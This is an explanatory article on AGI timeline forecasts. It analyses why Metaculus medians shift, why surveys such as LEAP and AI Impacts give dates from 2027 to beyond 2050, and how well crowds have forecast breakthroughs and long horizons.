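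The records from before 2024 are patchier. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the median for weakly general AI in February 2021 was 2036, with quartiles of 2029 and 2059. In 2023 the news site The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020, so the early 2020 median must have been around 2051.

### Was AGI 50 years away in 2020?

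In forum comments in the spring of 2022, users recorded that Metaculus's median for general AI was 2032 in both August and November 2020, had risen to 2047 by October 2021, and had fallen to 2036 by the time they were writing. Even at its highest recorded point, the median was about 26 years away. This doesn't fit the common claim that Metaculus's forecasters thought AGI was 50 years away in 2020 and then cut that to less than ten within four years.

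The figure of 50 may come from a chart by the investment company ARK Invest (2024), based on Metaculus data. It shows the "expected years" until general AI falling from 80 to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8. The 80 is an average from before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, but the question on general AI didn't open until that August. At least the 80 must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps the question on weakly general AI.

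Another explanation is that the chart shows means, as the word "expected" suggests. The February 2021 forecast had a median 15 years away but put 10% of the probability more than a century away. If we count that 10% as exactly 100 years and spread the rest evenly between the known points, the mean is 31 years away, and a realistic tail would push it higher. A mean of 50 years is therefore compatible with a much earlier median. The 50-year claim seems to be wrong as a statement about the median for general AI.

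According to the correction in the comments, the first few hundred forecasters started with a date close to today's, moved it 15 years later, and then moved it back. This differs from the usual account, in which forecasters have steadily realized how fast AI is advancing.

### News

Much of the movement matches news about AI models. Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* summarises a podcast in which Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, describes how forecasts swung that year. Dates moved sharply earlier after OpenAI released its o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, then later as people saw the models' limits. Metaculus's median moved the same way, from January 2032 to April 2030 and then to June 2033.

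The drop in autumn 2026 followed surprisingly strong results, especially in mathematics. Todd had forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most people expected, and it reached nearly three times that. None of the conditions for general AI involves research mathematics, so such results can move the date only if forecasters take them as evidence about the speed of AI in general, including robotics. They seem to have done so. Between June and October 2026, the median for general AI moved 27 months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved only about ten, so most of the change came from a shorter gap between the two.

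In November, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by moving their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. The most optimistic of them had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These changes came two weeks after the newest Metaculus figures, so the crowd's date may have moved again.

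It is easy to match a change in the median to a headline afterwards, but forecasters rarely confirm the match. Metaculus lets users list and vote on "key factors" that would change the date, but these don't help much. In March 2026, their labels appeared to be the wrong way round. The factors labelled as making AGI come earlier included a war between China and Taiwan, strong US regulation and a collapse in funding for AI companies, while more reliable AI agents were labelled as making it come later.

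### Newcomers and recency weights

The median can also move because different people are forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* makes this point, so it follows named individuals, whose forecasts change only when they revise them.

In spring 2022, when the median for general AI fell by six years to 2036, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 within a month. About 60 of the newcomers arrived within a few days. If all 70 newcomers had forecast after everyone else, today's recency weights would give them 87% of the total weight. The fall could have come almost entirely from newcomers who had just read that spring's exciting papers, even if no earlier forecaster changed their mind.

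The same calculation works for later changes. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Metaculus gained 62 forecasters, and the crowd's probability of general AI by the start of 2032 rose from 50% to about 55%. If the newcomers were the latest to forecast, they had 56% of the weight. If the others stayed at 50%, the newcomers only had to average about 60% to cause the whole rise.

From June to October 2026 the rounded number of forecasters stayed at 1,900, so up to 99 newcomers could have joined, and they could hold 69% of the weight. These are upper limits, because regular visitors also update when there is news. The published figures don't show who updated, so nobody outside Metaculus can tell how much of a change comes from people changing their minds.

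A comparison with named forecasters suggests that the difference matters. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that everyone in its collection who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Metaculus's median moved later, from September 2032 in March to February 2033 in June. Either Metaculus's forecasters disagreed with the people in FutureSearch's collection, or they also moved to earlier dates and other causes offset the effect on the median.

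### Changed readings of the criteria

Forecasters can change their answer without changing their view of AI, because they read the question differently. One may answer from the title, then read the criteria, see that a robot has to assemble a model car, and add three years. Another may notice that a developer's statement is enough to meet the criteria and subtract a few years. Once AI passes the written tests, forecasters focus more on the robot task than they did in 2020, when all four conditions looked hard.

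The wording has changed too. The older version on Manifold requires at least 75% accuracy in every exam subject as well as 90% on average. By March 2026, Metaculus had dropped the 75% condition. This made the question easier to satisfy, because one subject with many faulty answer keys could have blocked a system that was excellent at everything else. The change probably had little effect on the date, because the knowledge requirement isn't the slowest to meet, but it means forecasts from different years are not strictly about the same event.

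### Time passing

Even with no news, no newcomers and no rereading, a date should move as time passes. Take Anna, Ben and Carla again, whose linear pool starts with its median at year 12.5. Suppose five years go by without a breakthrough and nobody changes their model. The published median now depends on what they do with their forecasts:

- If they leave their old forecasts standing, the median stays at year 12.5, and 30% of the pooled probability lies on dates that have already passed.
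- If each of them submits a new forecast with the same hazard rate, the median moves to year 17.5.
- If someone treats the pooled curve as a single forecast and rules out the first five years, the median moves to year 26.

The last method moves the date the most because it also lowers Anna's weight. On Metaculus, people update at different times, so the published curve is a mixture of the first two cases.

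The formula for ruling out the past is simple. If F(t) was the probability of the event by date *t*, and it has not happened by date *s*, the new probability is

[F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

This is never higher than F(t), so time alone can only move the median and the quartiles later. From December 2024 to June 2026, for example, the 25% date for general AI moved 20 months later and the median 13 months later, but the 75% date moved almost two years earlier. The passage of time can explain the first two changes but not the third. Some forecasters must have become more confident that AGI would arrive by about 2040, or more confident forecasters must have joined.

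The formula also shows how the forecast for weakly general AI can stay about two years away and still be responding to evidence. The crowd's curve from December 2024 gave only about a 40% chance that the event would happen by June 2026. If we rule out that period and spread the remaining probability evenly between the quartiles, the median moves from December 2026 to about early 2029. The published median in June 2026 was June 2028, which is earlier than we would expect from the passage of time alone, so something else, presumably encouraging news, had pulled it forward.

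### Why a rational forecast should not drift

A forecaster who expects to raise their probability next month should raise it now. Suppose someone gives an event a 40% chance and knows that a test result is coming. They think there is a 25% chance of a good result, which would raise their forecast to 70%, and a 75% chance of a bad one, which would lower it to 30%. The average of their future forecasts is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, the same as today's forecast. If the average were 50%, they would be leaving something they already believe out of today's forecast.

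For any rational forecast, the expected value of tomorrow's probability is today's probability. Mathematicians call a sequence of probabilities with this property a *martingale*. The probability can still move a lot, and a rise doesn't have to be as likely as a fall. In the example, a fall is three times as likely as a rise, but the rise is three times as large.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the start of 2032, but not to the median date. Ben always gives the event a 5% hazard rate, so his median is always 13.9 years away and moves one year later with every uneventful year. We can predict this drift perfectly, and Ben is still rational. The drift appears only because we follow him in the cases where nothing happens. In the other cases, the event occurs and the question ends. Readers of an open question see only the uneventful cases, so they should expect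 its date to move later.

For the same reason, past movement in the crowd's date is a poor basis for correcting it. ARK Invest's chart extends the falling line in two ways, one assuming that the forecast is "well-tuned" and the other that the forecasters' error continues. The second line assumes that forecasters will keep cutting their dates just because they have done so before. Anyone who relied on it in January 2024 would still have been wrong more than two years later, since the median in June 2026 was later than at the end of 2024.

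A crowd can also break the martingale rule even when all its members follow it. At the start, Anna, Ben and Carla's pool gives a 50% chance of a breakthrough by year 12.5 and a 30% chance of one within the first five years. If the breakthrough comes in those five years, the probability that it happens by year 12.5 rises to 100%. If it doesn't, they submit new forecasts and the pooled probability drops to 39%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 57%, so the pooled probability predictably rises by seven points on average. This happens because the pool restores Anna's full weight after five years without a breakthrough, which counted against her forecast.

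### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

Drift is hard to detect because a forecast can overreact in both directions and end up where it started. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) develops a test for this overreaction. It defines the *movement* of a forecast as the sum of its squared changes, and its *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

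The proof takes one step. Let *p* be today's probability and *q* tomorrow's, with E for the expected value. Since the average of *q* is *p*,

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)].

The left side is the expected movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up each side over the days in a period gives the result for that period.

For example, a forecast that goes from 50% to 80% has a movement of 0.3² = 0.09, and its uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If it then returns to 50% and rises to 80% again, the movement is 0.27, but the total fall in uncertainty is still 0.09. A forecaster who does this regularly is overreacting to news. One who regularly reaches near-certainty with little movement is reacting too weakly or started out too unsure.

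We can try this on the general AI question by estimating the probability of AGI by the start of 2032 from the published quartiles, again spreading the probability evenly between them. The estimates are 50% in December 2024, 55% in February 2025, 47% in August, 42% in October, 43% in June 2026 and 55% in October 2026. The changes of 5, 8, 5, 1 and 12 percentage points give a movement of about 0.026. Uncertainty fell by only 0.0025, from 0.25 to 0.2475, so the forecast moved about ten times as much as the fall in uncertainty would justify on average.

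The forecast's path is weak evidence of overreaction, because the equality holds only on average and a single path can stray far from it. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each of the five changes, the forecast would have ended this close to its starting point about a quarter of the time. Some of the movement could also have come from changes in who was forecasting, or from errors in reading probabilities off three published dates.

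Augenblick and Rabin's test needs many forecasts on separate questions, so that chance movements average out. They applied it to large sets of forecasts by individuals, algorithms and markets. For AGI there are only a few questions, and the same news moves the forecasts on all of them.

Critics of recent AI forecasts suspect that forecasters react too late. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that many of the updates in November 2026 looked like people making up for a failure to update months earlier. Todd likewise found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow. If forecasters do react late, their next changes are partly predictable, and someone who noticed the delay in June 2026 could have guessed that the median would move to an earlier date. But forecasters who use all the evidence they have can also be surprised repeatedly in the same direction,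 especially when the surprises share a cause. Two years of movement on one question is too little evidence to determine which explanation is right.

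## Why do different groups of forecasters give dates from 2027 to 2050 and later?

In late October 2026, Metaculus's median date for general AI was November 2030, decades earlier than some other prominent forecasts. That spring, the median expert on the LEAP panel had given 2050. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest in a series of surveys of people who publish AI papers, came out in September. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their 50% date for all occupations was 2098. In November, the AI Futures Project settled on 2027 for an AI that can take over AI research.

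| Forecast | Event | Condition | Who answered | Result | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes written tests and a long conversation test, and assembles a model car | None | About 1,900 volunteers | Median November 2030 | October 2026 |
| Manifold | The same, in older wording | None | 23 traders with play money | Mean about 2036 | April 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that an affordable commercial AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Panel of over 330 | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
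| LEAP superforecasters | The same | The same | Panel of 60 | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted (2023 wording) | 1,580 researchers, shared with the row below | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None | See above | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |
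| AI Futures Project | *Superhuman AI researcher*, which can take over AI research | No substantial deliberate slowdown | The project's own forecasters | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | *Top-expert-dominating AI*, which can automate all white-collar work | The same | The same | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

The only market in the table uses play money, which avoids tying up real stakes for decades.

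### Different events

LEAP's 2026 survey shows how much a definition matters, because the same people gave dates for two events. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and expected AGI by 2050. The superforecasters' dates were 2028 and 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so the gap was about the same.

LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to excel in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the institute's write-up instead defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This second definition compares AI with a higher standard of human performance but allows some exceptions. A forecaster who expects AI to struggle with a few unusual professions could give very different dates for the two definitions.

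Under a weaker definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would exist within five years. Cybernews surveyed different people from LEAP's experts, and did so five months later, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

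Some forecasts are about what AI could do, and others are about what people will use it for. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs. The post separately forecasts a median of ten more years before AI actually does half of them. Adding the two medians gives roughly 2044. Someone who saw only the 2044 date might think the author was much more sceptical about AI's abilities than he is.

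### Different words for nearly the same event

The gap between AI Impacts' two dates is harder to justify. It has appeared in every round of the survey:

| Year of survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gave them as 45 and 122 years after the survey. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Grace, Stewart and colleagues make this point about the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

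AI Impacts put the two questions to different respondents, so no one had to answer both and notice the inconsistency. Those who got the occupation question had first estimated when machines could do particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver. This may have made them think of the hardest jobs, while the others thought of tasks in general. But this is a guess, and Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

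Articles that give a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one, which is for tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one also gave the date for occupations, and the other 13 gave neither.

### Different conditions

LEAP's 2050 is a *conditional* median. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it does, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the two gives

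0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

or roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' conditional quartiles were 2039 and 2065, which become about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, and that is halfway between the median and the upper quartile, at about 2057.

These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give chances of 100%, 80% and 30% that AGI arrives before 2100. They also give chances of 80%, 50% and 20% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. We don't know which answers came from the same person. If those most confident of AGI also expect it soonest, their overall chances by 2050 are 80%, 40% and 6%, with a median of 40%. Pairing the answers in other ways gives medians from 16% to 50%, even though the medians of the two separate sets of answers remain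 80% and 50%.

Unlike Metaculus's forecast, LEAP's assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. Without this assumption, the gap between their medians grows from 19 years to about 27.

The AI Futures Project's condition, that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, has a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule out top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. The forecasters' range of 35–65% would then fall to 26–49%. thezvi notes that companies or governments may limit the pace of development, which would make these timelines longer.

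AI Impacts also set a condition in 2023, telling respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, but only in the question about tasks. This could explain part of the gap between tasks and occupations, but probably not much of it. The pooled forecast for tasks gave 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Even if a disruption would stop AI progress for good, respondents would have to put its chance at 37.5% to move the median for tasks to 2110, close to the date for occupations, since 0.625 × 80% = 50%.

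### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which an event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. It asks the other half for the probability that the event will have happened within certain numbers of years. If people had a fixed curve in mind, both formats would reveal the same one. The median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them, show that this isn't so:

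| Event and probability | Wait when asked for the year | Wait when asked for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| Every task, 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| All occupations, 10% | 40 years | 50 years |

For tasks, asking forecasters for a probability doubled the wait they predicted. Those asked for a probability gave a 30% chance within 20 years, while the others gave 50%.

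One possible reason is that asking for the year when the probability reaches 50% assumes that it eventually will. Someone who doubts this still has to write down a year, and may not think of writing one thousands of years away. Asking for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years lets them answer 0%, but those numbers also suggest a time scale. Neither format clearly shows what people really think.

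AI Impacts combines the answers from both halves of its respondents, which is why its 2023 headline of 2047 falls between the 20-year and 40-year answers. If it had asked everyone for a year, the headline would have been earlier. LEAP also uses both formats, but it asks for a probability for the whole century and then for dates. Metaculus's forecasters can compare their curve's median with its probability for any year, so they are more likely to notice when the two don't fit their beliefs.

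The dates also depend on how researchers summarise the answers. Adamczewski gave the two 2023 questions equal weight and took the median probability at each date instead of the average. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. He has little confidence that the median pools these answers better than the average. He is more confident that a summary should give at least two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates.

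Some headline dates are the forecaster's most likely year rather than the median. While Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues were writing the scenario *AI 2027*, his median for the rapid takeoff it describes moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept 2027 in the title because he still considered it the most likely year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When a forecast's probability distribution is lopsided, the most likely year and the median can be much more than one year apart.

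### Who answers

On LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks, the median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups answered the same question in the same weeks, so their answers can be compared directly. Superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting, and experts, who know more about AI, differed by only two years here and by three years on AGI. The public was much further from both groups.

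The label "expert" also covers people with very different views. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that which conference they attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were less uncertain. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to attend such a conference, and once there they mostly meet others who agree, so recruiting there can distort a survey. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the 170 respondents to an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom came from a conference on AGI.

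AI Impacts avoids that problem by inviting everyone who published at six leading venues. For its latest survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The low response rate may matter less than it seems to, because Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

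The invitation list may be a bigger problem. Leading AI companies now publish less at these venues, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Including more company researchers would therefore probably make AI Impacts' dates earlier, but it is less clear that the dates would be more accurate. People at these companies see unreleased systems, but they also chose to work there, and many have a financial stake in rapid progress.

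Answers to a related question about risk suggest that self-selection can have a very large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, although the wording also differed slightly and the two surveys were more than two years apart.

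Metaculus's forecasters choose their questions too, and people who think AGI is close are probably more likely to visit a question about it. The published figures don't show how much this affects the date. Unlike respondents to an open survey, the AI Futures Project's forecasters work together and use the same model. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the wider community worried about AI takeover as a small world. When several of its members move their forecasts earlier in the same week, they may all be responding to one piece of evidence and to each other.

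### When they answered

AI Impacts published its latest answers 21 months after collecting them. The date for tasks had moved five years earlier between its 2023 and 2024 surveys, so by then the researchers might well have given a date earlier than 2042.

LEAP's panelists answered before Metaculus's forecast date fell by 27 months between June and October 2026. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project shifted their dates even faster. In August the project described its timelines as only slightly shorter than before, but by late November one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, had moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

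The main reason was METR's estimate, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Even after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, the plausible range was still 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate. Forecasters can therefore reasonably change their dates now or wait for the data, depending on how much they trust METR.

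### How much is real disagreement?

The AI Futures Project and Metaculus give different dates, but they may not disagree. Metaculus's question requires an AI that can assemble a model car and fool hostile judges, and a superhuman AI researcher doesn't have to do either. One person could therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still expect Metaculus's question to resolve as late as 2030.

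LEAP's date is eight years later than AI Impacts', or about 15 without LEAP's condition, and their definitions can't explain the gap. AI Impacts' "every task" includes physical work, which LEAP leaves out, so the definitions alone should make LEAP's date earlier. LEAP's requirement that most panelists agree may delay its date somewhat. The rest of the gap must come from differences in format, in who answered, or in their views about AI.

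Definitions also explain only part of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. Top-expert-dominating AI is close to LEAP's AGI, but LEAP's AGI must also be on sale, meet a price limit and convince a panel. Even if these extra steps took ten years, the project's forecasters would still give a 35–65% chance of LEAP's event before 2038, while LEAP's experts gave about 20% by 2039. Ten years is how long Astral Codex Ten expects AI to need to take over half of all knowledge work. Part of the remaining gap comes from the slowdown condition and from METR's report, which LEAP's experts had not seen.

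The fairer comparison of LEAP with Metaculus uses Metaculus's figures from June 2026, soon after LEAP's survey. Metaculus's crowd then gave a 75% chance of general AI by June 2041, while LEAP's answers imply about a 24% chance of its own event by that date. The median dates were 2033 for Metaculus and about 2057 for LEAP. Allowing a generous ten years for LEAP's stricter requirements would explain less than half of that 24-year gap. Differences in question format and in how forecasters were selected could account for some of the remaining 14 years, but nobody has asked both groups the same question.

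The eight-hour software tasks give the clearest evidence of real disagreement, because everyone was forecasting almost the same event. If the longest 80% horizon doubled every four to six months from its level in May 2026, it would reach eight hours by about January 2027. LEAP's median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. These people can't have been thinking of a robot or a profession that resists automation, so they must have expected progress on this measure to slow down or known little about the trend.

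Forecasters who know the trend well also disagree about what it means. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. The AI Futures Project gives more weight to METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Thezvi accepts that finding but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which differs modestly from the project's estimate for that event. Naam disagrees with the project much more, because he doubts that the trend measures the ability that matters.

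## How well have crowds done on breakthroughs and on long horizons?

Past results could help readers choose between these groups, but the record of date questions is easy to misread. Suppose a crowd forecasts 100 different breakthroughs and gives each a constant hazard rate and a median wait of ten years, and that these probabilities are correct. After five years, about 29 of the breakthroughs will have happened, after an average wait of 2.4 years. Someone who checks only these resolved questions would find that every median was too late, by 7.6 years on average, even though the forecasts were correct.

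Statisticians call the cause *censoring*. For the other 71 breakthroughs, we know only that the wait is longer than five years, so a list of resolved questions leaves them out. Leaving them out favours forecasters who give early dates. The table compares three crowds after five years, assuming the true median wait for every question is ten years.

| Crowd's median | Average error on resolved questions | Breakthroughs it expected in five years | Score including open questions |
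|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.6 years too late | 50 | 0.143 |
| 10 years (correct) | 7.6 years too late | 29 | 0.124 |
| 20 years | 17.6 years too late | 16 | 0.131 |

The crowd with a median of five years looks best on the resolved questions alone, even though it expected 50 breakthroughs by now and only 29 have happened.

The last column, where lower is better, corrects this. For every past date, we know whether each breakthrough had happened by then, so we can give the crowd's probability for that date a Brier score. Averaging these scores from the opening of the question to the present, *s* years later, gives

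(1/s) ∫₀ˢ [F(t) − H(t)]² dt,

where F(t) is the crowd's probability and H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. This is the continuous ranked probability score, cut off at today's date. For the correct crowd, a question that is still open after five years scores 0.03, and one whose event came after two years scores 0.37. The many good scores on open questions balance the few bad ones on early surprises.

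The same data also give the true rate. The 29 resolved questions were open for a total of 68 years and the 71 unresolved ones for 355, so there were 29 events in 423 question-years. That is a hazard rate of 6.9% a year, which implies a median time to resolution of about ten years.

No score can test the part of a forecast that is still in the future. Two crowds that agree about the next five years but differ by decades after that will have identical records for those five years. Collections of famous failed predictions are a biased sample, because a list of overdue breakthroughs contains only dates that were too early.

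### Forecasts over 25 years

A simpler way to avoid censoring is to ask for the probability that something happens within a fixed period, and to score every answer when the period ends. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did this for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They used forecasts that Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

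Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change, through secession, war or negotiation. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation and nine as experts on borders. The table gives their Brier scores.

| Topic and period | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
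|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column is the score for giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. Forecasters could not have known that share in advance, which makes the score hard to beat. Experts on proliferation clearly beat it over 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts also had fewer false alarms as a share of their forecasts above 50%. The event failed to happen in 23% of those cases, compared with 45% for non-experts.

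Expertise on borders made no measurable difference to forecast accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that well-understood science explains what building a bomb requires, while political science has no comparable explanation of why borders move.

This is probably the best evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, but it is thin. All the nuclear events came from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups forecast them. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round to the nearest 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. A first-of-its-kind technology is harder to forecast because forecasters can't compare twenty candidates to see which is closest.

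A single event could also have changed the ranking. In 1997, the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the non-experts put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no such attack happened. If one had, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts.

People adjusted their probabilities too little for longer periods. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and its yearly chance stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most people who gave 10% or more for five years gave less for the longer periods than this calculation implies. Someone who says 20% for five years and only 40% for 25 has cut the yearly chance from over 4% in the first five years to under 1.5% in the last 20, perhaps without noticing. If people did the same on the AGI question, they would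 give too much probability to very late dates.

Averaging helped most over the longest period, and the average beat most of the individual forecasters. A more elaborate method that tries to combine forecasters' different information did best over 5 and 10 years, but the plain average did slightly better over 25. This fits the view that extremizing works better on short questions, where people know different facts, than on long ones.

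### Why older forecasts are hard to grade

It would be quicker to learn from forecasts that people made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much from the old forecasts.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 dated the use of "reliable" weather forecasts to between 1972 and 1988, but gave no standard of accuracy. Another dated wide access to a central data storage facility to between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions.

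Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1967, someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the true figure, but the two figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most early forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There was rarely a simple method to compare them with, such as extending a trend, so nobody can tell whether they were skilful or had just picked easy questions. Many had little reason to be careful, since even the best-known studies seem never to have later checked their own forecasts.

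Metaculus avoids most of these problems because its forecasters give probabilities, its questions have written criteria, and it keeps every forecast. But it has existed for only about a decade, so very few of its forecasts have run for ten years.

### Metaculus's record on AI

In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of all its resolved questions about AI, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numbers or dates. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes-or-no questions, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On the number and date questions, its continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, better than the 0.172 from spreading the probability evenly over each question's range.

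The yes-or-no score of 0.207, which critics had described as close to chance, means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The perfect crowd in the example above happens to get the same score for its forecasts of what would happen within five years. In simulations that assumed Metaculus's crowd was perfectly calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The data are therefore consistent with a well-calibrated crowd, but 64 questions are too few to show that it was one.

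The comparison on the other 88 questions is more favourable to Metaculus, and the result is almost certainly not due to chance. But the baseline, an even spread of probability, is easy to beat. On the AGI question, it would put most of the probability in the 22nd century. The record also covers only resolved questions, so any date questions among them are subject to censoring. The topics include company finances, laws and export bans, and Metaculus cautions that a good record across them doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular question.

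No comparable update on AI seems to have appeared since. Metaculus reports that its Community Prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site over every two-year period since 2016, on questions of all kinds. That is a good reason to prefer it to a typical member's forecast, but the ranking doesn't measure how far off the whole crowd was.

Open Philanthropy (2023) checked whether forecasts in an AI tournament it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 tended to be too high or too low. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. These questions asked how high some measure would be, and the forecasts showed no bias overall. But forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

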